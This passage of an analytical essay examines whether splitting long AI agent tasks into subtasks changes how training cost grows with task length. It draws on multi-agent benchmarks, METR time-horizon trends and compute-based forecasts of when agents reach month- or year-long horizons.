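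The same caution applies to the group's error amplification figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the run records. Measured by failed tasks, amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Sequential steps can still suit splitting if little information has to pass between them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave agents written instructions for parts of 64 long tasks, either by loading them into the main agent's context or by giving them to a subagent. Subagents did better when the instructions specified exactly what the subagent would receive and return. With looser instructions, a single context worked as well or better. In one task, one subagent scans software for known vulnerabilities and another turns the findings into standard records, so the second needs little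 more than the scan report and a few settings. Subagents used more tokens in total, but for stronger models they shortened the longest context on more than 80% of tasks.

The group derived those precise specifications from successful attempts at the same tasks, and obtained them for only 64 of the benchmark's 87 tasks. A developer who has to solve a task before knowing how to divide it has already incurred much of the cost that splitting was supposed to avoid.

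### Whether coordination outgrows the task

An overhead of 3 to 10 times doesn't by itself support the answer that splitting moves the cost, because an overhead that is the same at every task length raises the constant factor without changing the exponent. Suppose splitting lowers the exponent by one and, without overhead, would break even with flat training at 20 pieces. A tenfold overhead would move the break-even point to 200 pieces, or to 2,000 if splitting lowered the exponent by only a half.

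Kim and colleagues estimated how total turns grow with the number of agents, not with the length of the task. In their team comparison, turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. They fitted this formula to small teams and added agents to tasks of a fixed size, so it may not hold when a project and its team grow in proportion. If it did, a project ten times longer would take about 53 times as many turns, which would be strong evidence for the moved-cost answer. The fit also combined teams that communicate in different ways. With three agents, teams that never communicated took 11.4 turns and teams that debated took 26.1. Costs could grow more slowly in a hierarchy where each agent deals with a fixed number of others, provided its reports stay short.

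Better instructions can reduce overhead too. Early versions of Anthropic's research system launched as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Given a vague brief about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's main remedy was a prompt that told the lead agent to use one agent for simple facts, two to four for comparisons, and more than ten only for complex research. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

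Reinforcement learning could teach an orchestrator the same restraint and how to write shorter, clearer briefs. The figures above come from untrained teams, so they may overstate the overhead that remains after training. Measuring any reduction would require comparing the same team's overhead on the same tasks before and after training.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured integration failures directly. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in the same open-source library. Two agents write one feature each in separate copies of the code and can message each other while working. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Messages reduced the number of conflicting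 edits but didn't raise the success rate, partly because agents didn't do what they had said they would or misjudged what their partner was doing.

Halving the success rate doubles the expected number of attempts per success, and the agents' messages add to the cost. The loss would probably be smaller in the invoicing project, because Khatua and colleagues chose features likely to conflict and had the agents work at the same time, whereas an agent building piece 12 can read the finished code of pieces 1 to 11. Newer models may also cooperate better.

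With more than two pieces, the number of tries depends on when the agent finds faults. If it tests only once, at the end, the number grows exponentially with the number of joins, as in the earlier example of a solution built from blocks. If it tests each join right after making it, and redoes the newest piece until the join works, the number grows almost linearly.

Fixing a failure sometimes means redoing earlier pieces as well as the newest one. If piece 14 fails because of a badly chosen column in piece 1, the agent has to change piece 1 and whatever depends on it. Suppose each new piece exposes one such fault, and repairing it means rebuilding half of the finished pieces. The 20-piece project then takes 95 rebuilds and the 200-piece project takes 9,950, about 105 times as many. Integration work therefore grows linearly with the number of pieces if repairs stay local, but quadratically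 if new pieces keep exposing faults that require rebuilding a fixed share of the finished pieces.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and found that faults often surfaced long after they entered. In the 88 runs from their larger collection, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before a fault surfaced was 67% of the run. Most of the computation in a typical failed run therefore came after the run had gone wrong.

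The delay was also longer in the system with longer runs. Its median run was 33 steps and its median delay was 18, compared with 9 and 5 for the other system. In both, the median delay was a little over half the median run length. If that share stays the same on longer tasks, the wasted work lengthens each failed attempt by a constant factor. The exponent rises only if longer projects also contain more such faults, each needing its own repair.

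Splitting caused only some of these failures. In 10 of the 95 runs, the failure began when a manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task. Most of the rest began with wrong decisions or invented facts, which a single agent could also produce. An AI model labelled where each failure started, and its label was within one step of the earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one. This agreement reasonably supports the finding that errors enter early, but not the exact percentages.

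Integration can take much less work when a complete check exists for every part. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The work took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. The system kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files. Once a statement is fixed, any proof that passes the checker is acceptable, and an agent that uses the theorem doesn't need to read its proof. Jonsson and colleagues' theorem assumes that equally good solutions to a subtask leave the rest of the task in the same state, and the Lean project comes close to meeting that condition. The invoicing system's database tables have no comparable check.

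Clean interfaces also let many agents work at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced the formal proof. It took 30 hours, compared with eleven days for the first run in September, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026). That is about nine times faster, but the first run used only dozens of agents and a different model. The comparison shows how much time splitting can save on a suitable task, but it gives little information about total computation.

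### How many full-length attempts remain

In the first section's example, subtask training and full-length attempts cost the same for the original project. Making the project ten times longer raised the total cost 10-fold if the number of full-length attempts stayed constant, and 55-fold if that number grew in proportion to length. The table adds two other growth rates for the number of attempts. It assumes that the original project needs 10,000 units of subtask training and 100 full-length attempts at 100 units each, and that the costs of subtask training and of each attempt grow in proportion to length.

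| Full-length attempts needed | Number at 10 times the length | Total cost at 10 times the length | Total cost at 100 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 100 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Grow as the square root of length | 316 | 21-fold | 550-fold |
| Grow in proportion to length | 1,000 | 55-fold | 5,050-fold |
| Grow as the square of length | 10,000 | 505-fold | about 500,000-fold |

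If the number of attempts grows as H to the power β, their total cost grows as H to the power 1 + β, because each attempt also gets longer. When H is large enough, the total cost of training grows with the same exponent. Even the top row may underestimate the cost, since it assumes that subtasks need no extra training in a longer project, even though each one has to be more reliable.

A rising need for full-length attempts can be hard to detect at first. Suppose the original project needs only one full-length attempt, and the number needed grows in proportion to project length. Making the project ten times longer raises the total cost 10.9-fold, which is close to linear growth. The next two tenfold increases in length raise the cost 18-fold and then 55-fold. An experiment on short projects could therefore find nearly linear growth even though the exponent approaches 2 as projects get longer.

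The number of full-length attempts needed depends partly on how much the agent learns from each one. Suppose the 20-piece project has 10 distinct faults in how its pieces fit together and the 200-piece project has 100. If an attempt ends at its first fault, the agent needs at least 10 attempts to see every fault in the short project and at least 100 in the long one. If an attempt can continue past a fault and each join has its own test, one attempt might reveal them all. The number of attempts could also stay the same as projects get longer if the faults are of only a few kinds, so that learning to write a clear brief for piece 3 also helps with piece 150.

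Short attempts that start from a saved project can address some of these faults, such as a bad join between pieces 11 and 12. But to learn how its choices in piece 1 affect piece 14, an agent has to keep building on its own version of piece 1 through much of the project.

The training experiments described earlier don't show the growth rate. Dang and colleagues came closest, but they compared the need for long sessions at only two lengths, and they trained by imitation, which doesn't require the agent to find out for itself how to succeed.

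Splitting can still save a lot even if the number of full-length attempts needed grows in proportion to project length. Suppose flat training needs 1,000 full-length attempts where the split method needs 100, and both numbers grow in that way. Flat training then costs 100,000 units for the original project and 10 million for one ten times longer, while the split method costs 20,000 and 1.1 million. The saving rises from 5-fold to about 9-fold, then levels off at 10-fold for still longer projects, where both costs grow as the square of the length.

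## Time-horizon trends and what forecasts assume about training cost

Forecasters had to assume some relation between task length and training cost long before anyone could measure it. In July 2020, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

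training operations = operations per subjective second × seconds per effective horizon × number of effective horizons

A subjective second is the amount of running a model does that corresponds to a second of human thought. The effective horizon length is, roughly, how much experience the model must go through before it gets feedback on whether it is doing better. It is about a second for predicting the next word, and could be months or years for managing a company. The third quantity, the number of such experiences, depends on the size of the model but not on how long each experience lasts.

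In the formula C(H) = N(H) × c(H), this means that N stays constant and c grows in proportion to length, so the exponent α is 1. The linear-growth answer has the same exponent, but Cotra reached it without splitting, by assuming that longer experiences are no harder to learn from. The estimates were very large because every experience had to be full-length. Cotra gave the most weight to an approach that scales up existing kinds of neural network to roughly the computing power of the human brain. Its median ran from about 10³¹ operations for short effective horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones, a ratio of ten million, which is about the number of seconds in four months.

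Cotra called the effective horizon the biggest source of uncertainty in this part of the forecast and considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. A long horizon might be necessary because natural selection shaped some human abilities over generations that each lasted years. But a model that handles customer service calls might have an effective horizon much shorter than a call, because much of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at nearly every word.

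*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later post by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, argued that applying the formula naively overestimates the cost of long tasks, because developers can use transfer or a curriculum to do most of the training on short tasks and only a small final part on long ones. The post suggested estimating the cost of each training phase separately, with its own horizon length.

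For example, suppose a model learns from a million one-minute tasks, 10,000 one-hour tasks and 100 month-long tasks (167 working hours each). This takes about 43,000 hours of experience, compared with about 170 million if all the tasks lasted a month. But the 100 long tasks still account for 39% of the total, and making them ten times longer would raise the total 4.5-fold. A curriculum therefore removes most of Cotra's multiplier, but the cost still depends on task length. The Epoch researcher described the evidence as weak and acknowledged that nobody knew how to break a long task into short learning problems or how much each would matter.

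### The measured trend

Since 2025, most forecasts have started from a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve of success rate against how long the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

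Growth has since been faster. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only about 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

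Kwa and colleagues expected that, on balance, training models as agents would speed up the growth in time horizons. They thought reinforcement learning on whole tasks might lengthen horizons more cheaply than pretraining does, which would keep growth fast. They also thought the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost from the easiest improvements, with slower growth to follow.

### From exponent to doubling time

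If the compute needed for training grows as H^α, where H is task length, doubling H multiplies it by 2^α. A developer whose compute doubles every D months gets that much more in α × D months, so the task length it can train for doubles over the same period. The table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which makes D 6 months, and that nothing else improves. It also assumes for now that the number of steps in a task rises in proportion to human working time. The last two columns start from a horizon of 27 hours.

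| Exponent α | Horizon doubles every | Wait for a one-month horizon (167 hours) | Wait for a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months | 8 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 16 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 32 months | 75 months |

If splitting tasks lowered the exponent relating training cost to task length from 2 to 1, agents would reach a one-year time horizon about three years sooner, and the gain would be greater for longer horizons.

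A constant-factor saving, by contrast, gives a one-time gain. If splitting cuts training cost by a factor of eight at every task length and α is 1, the same budget covers tasks eight times longer. That is three doublings, or 18 months of progress. The gain in time is 18 months for any value of α, because compute takes that long to grow eightfold.

Kwa and colleagues made the same point about their own trend. Extrapolating from o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, they projected a one-month horizon 4.8 years after its release. Halving every measured horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

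### Which exponent each forecast needs

The conversion also works in reverse. Dividing a forecast's doubling time by the doubling time of compute gives the exponent the forecast requires. That exponent depends heavily on what counts as compute. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, so "effective compute" grows faster than the number of operations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in operations, that makes effective compute grow 14-fold a year, doubling about every 3.2 months.

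In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had raised that forecast to over 100 hours. To go from 12 to 100 hours in ten months, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months.

| Trend or forecast | Horizon doubles every | α needed, counting operations only | α needed, counting better algorithms too |
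|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| METR's January 2026 revision, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cotra's March 2026 forecast | 3.3 months | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The exponents below 1 in the third column can't apply to flat training alone, because doubling a task's length at least doubles the length of every attempt. Training cost could grow more slowly than task length only if agents learned long tasks mostly from shorter ones, or if something other than computation were improving.

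In the last column, the exponent falls from about 2 to about 1 as the trend speeds up. The linear-growth answer predicts this fall if developers began splitting tasks in training around 2024, but the fall doesn't confirm that answer, because a one-time reduction in training compute can produce the same acceleration. Suppose α is 1, operations grow fourfold a year, and developers gradually cut the operations needed to reach a given horizon by a factor of eight over 18 months. Compute growth gives three doublings in that time and the reduction gives three more, so the horizon doubles every 3 months, as it would at α = 0.5. After that it goes back to doubling every 6 months. The fast period in METR's data is too short to tell these two cases apart.

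Reinforcement learning could have provided such a boost by taking a larger share of training compute. Suppose its share rose from 1% to 40% over two years, while total training compute grew fourfold a year. Compute spent on reinforcement learning would have grown 640-fold, doubling every 2.6 months. If horizons depended on that compute alone, a 3.6-month doubling time for horizons would imply an exponent of 1.4. Once the share stopped rising, the horizon doubling time would lengthen to 8.4 months, even with the same exponent and the same growth in total compute.

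The timing fits this explanation about as well as it fits a change in the exponent. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, and notes that a similar acceleration in its own capability index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. However, scaling up reinforcement learning did not bring sudden jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce 8-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours, and the doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. These results don't fit a large saving that arrived all at once, but they are consistent with one that arrived gradually over several models.

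### Long horizons from modest compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and these may be the ones with the longest horizons.

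Even so, 10²⁶ is a hundred-thousandth of 10³¹, Cotra's 2020 median for neural networks with short effective horizons. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Cotra was estimating compute for a transformative model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. But the same formula can be applied to a model that has a trillion parameters, processes one token per subjective second, and needs about one experience per parameter. Training that model takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations if each experience lasts one second, and about 2 × 10²⁹, or 2,000 times Kaplan's limit, if each lasts 27 hours. With 10²⁶ operations, the experiences could average only 50 seconds.

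If those assumptions are roughly right, models with long horizons must have learned mostly from short feedback, as the Epoch researcher expected. The largest source of short feedback is pretraining, where every token provides some. So this is good evidence against using the full task length in Cotra's formula, but weak evidence on whether developers split long tasks into subtasks.

Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for one year's models, so it doesn't give an exponent either. Estimating α requires the compute and horizon of models from at least two dates. The figure does cast doubt on the fourfold growth in operations assumed above. If operations only doubled each year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, a 3.6-month doubling time would imply an exponent of about 0.8 instead of 1.1.

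Another difficulty is that splitting tasks is itself an algorithmic improvement, so the 3.5-fold figure may already include its benefit as growth in effective compute. If so, a forecaster who also lowers the exponent to account for splitting counts that benefit twice.

### A total that hides the agent training

Looking only at total training compute can also make it hard to see how steeply the compute for agent training rises with task length. Suppose pretraining takes 90 units of compute regardless of how the model is later used, agent training on tasks of a certain length takes another 10, and the compute for agent training grows as the square of task length.

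| Task length | Pretraining | Agent training | Total | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 90 | 640 | 730 | 1.5 |

A forecaster who saw only the totals for the first two rows would conclude that doubling task length raises training cost by 30%, even though the part of training that teaches long tasks has become four times as expensive. Growth in the total reflects the true exponent only once agent training makes up most of the cost. Until then, horizons can rise quickly at modest total compute even under the moved-cost answer, in which a growing need for full-length training keeps α near 2.

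To rule this out, forecasters would need developers to report pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published how their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has fallen over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use this measure to set common limits on how fast they advance. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have had very different amounts of agent training.

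### Tying the horizon to compute

Whitfill and colleagues made the link between compute and horizons explicit. In their model, a time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ describes how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ/A^β. That growth can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms (A) end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute (E).

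Because both horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the researchers conclude that F is a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of all research compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons, because algorithmic progress slows along with the growth in training compute. Since γ is the inverse of the exponent α, the model also gives an estimate of α, though not one specific to agent training. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so γ × (1 + λ/β) is about 1. The 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms is also close to that rate, so λ/β is about 1. Therefore γ is about 0.5 and α is about 2.

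Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. When each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. This rose to 95% after they corrected for models trained on more or less data than is optimal for their size. The trend covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but levels off somewhat at the top, which would mean α rises with scale. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

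The regression measures how capable a model becomes with more training overall. In these families, the extra compute mostly went into larger models pretrained on text. An exponent of 2 for that relationship doesn't imply that reinforcement learning on tasks twice as long takes four times as much compute. Splitting tasks in agent training could change how much compute the reinforcement learning takes without changing the relationship the regression measures.

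The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is 7 years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens during the period of slow growth.

The projection was too slow for its first year. It assumed that compute would keep growing at close to its old rate until 2028, which implies that horizons would keep doubling about every 7 months. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, that gives about 12 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, more than twice as long, though on a different set of tasks. From 27 hours, even a 7-month doubling time would bring a one-month horizon by mid-2028, around when the projected slowdown would start. For that horizon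 to arrive as late as 2033, growth would now have to slow much earlier or much more sharply than the projection assumed.

It is harder to tell which part of the model failed. If α is still 2, a tenfold increase in horizon each year requires a 100-fold increase in effective compute. With operations growing fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 25-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Otherwise α must have fallen, or the larger share of reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost. The model also leaves out any speedup of research by AI systems, which Kwa and colleagues expected to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours.

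### Human hours and agent steps

All of these calculations use METR's horizon, which is measured in human working time, as if it were H. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent can often write a program in one go that a person would revise many times.

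If longer tasks allow more of this compression, steps grow more slowly than human hours. Suppose a task that takes people 16 times longer takes an agent only 4 times as many steps. A training cost that grows as the square of the number of steps would then grow in proportion to human hours. A forecaster using METR's data would correctly infer an exponent of 1 for human hours, even though an experiment that counted steps would correctly find an exponent of 2 for steps. Models may also need fewer steps for the same task than they used to, which would lengthen horizons without changing how cost depends on H.

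Errors in the human times affect the inferred exponent less than the choice of whether to count better algorithms. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the exponent by 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, however, and would change by a factor of 2.3 if there were a systematic error as large as the differences between people. METR (2026) reports comparable uncertainty from the choice of tasks, often a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

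A larger question is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how AI performs on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from a general capability index were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found internally and 41 times longer than Google's. For the most capable models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

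Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50% success, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 5 to 7 hours. That is still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure. If the ratio stayed at 33, it would only delay forecasts, by about 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts for real work need a higher exponent than forecasts for METR's tasks. One possible reason is that good automatic checks, which reinforcement learning relies on, are rarer in real work.

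### Projects longer than any measured task

Forecasts of month-long and year-long horizons also assume that the exponent stays the same beyond the longest tasks anyone has measured. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Its suite therefore leaves out the work that is easiest to divide, and the trend could understate how much splitting would help with projects in general.

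Cotra argued in March 2026 that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts that keep affecting one another. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always break up projects that take several years of work. If this also holds for agents, those that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some managing others.

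Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since people benefit from understanding more of a project than its written tickets contain. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that agents could complete without that understanding might itself take two months, so the manager agent would need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one. If dividing a project always takes a third of its length, the required horizon still grows in proportion to the project, and splitting lets agents do long projects 1.6 doublings sooner, or about 6 months at the current pace. If dividing takes 80 hours regardless of the project's size, the required horizon stops growing. At the current pace, models would reach an 80-hour horizon around May 2027, but that horizon is for tasks they complete half the time, and Cotra's argument requires agents that succeed consistently.
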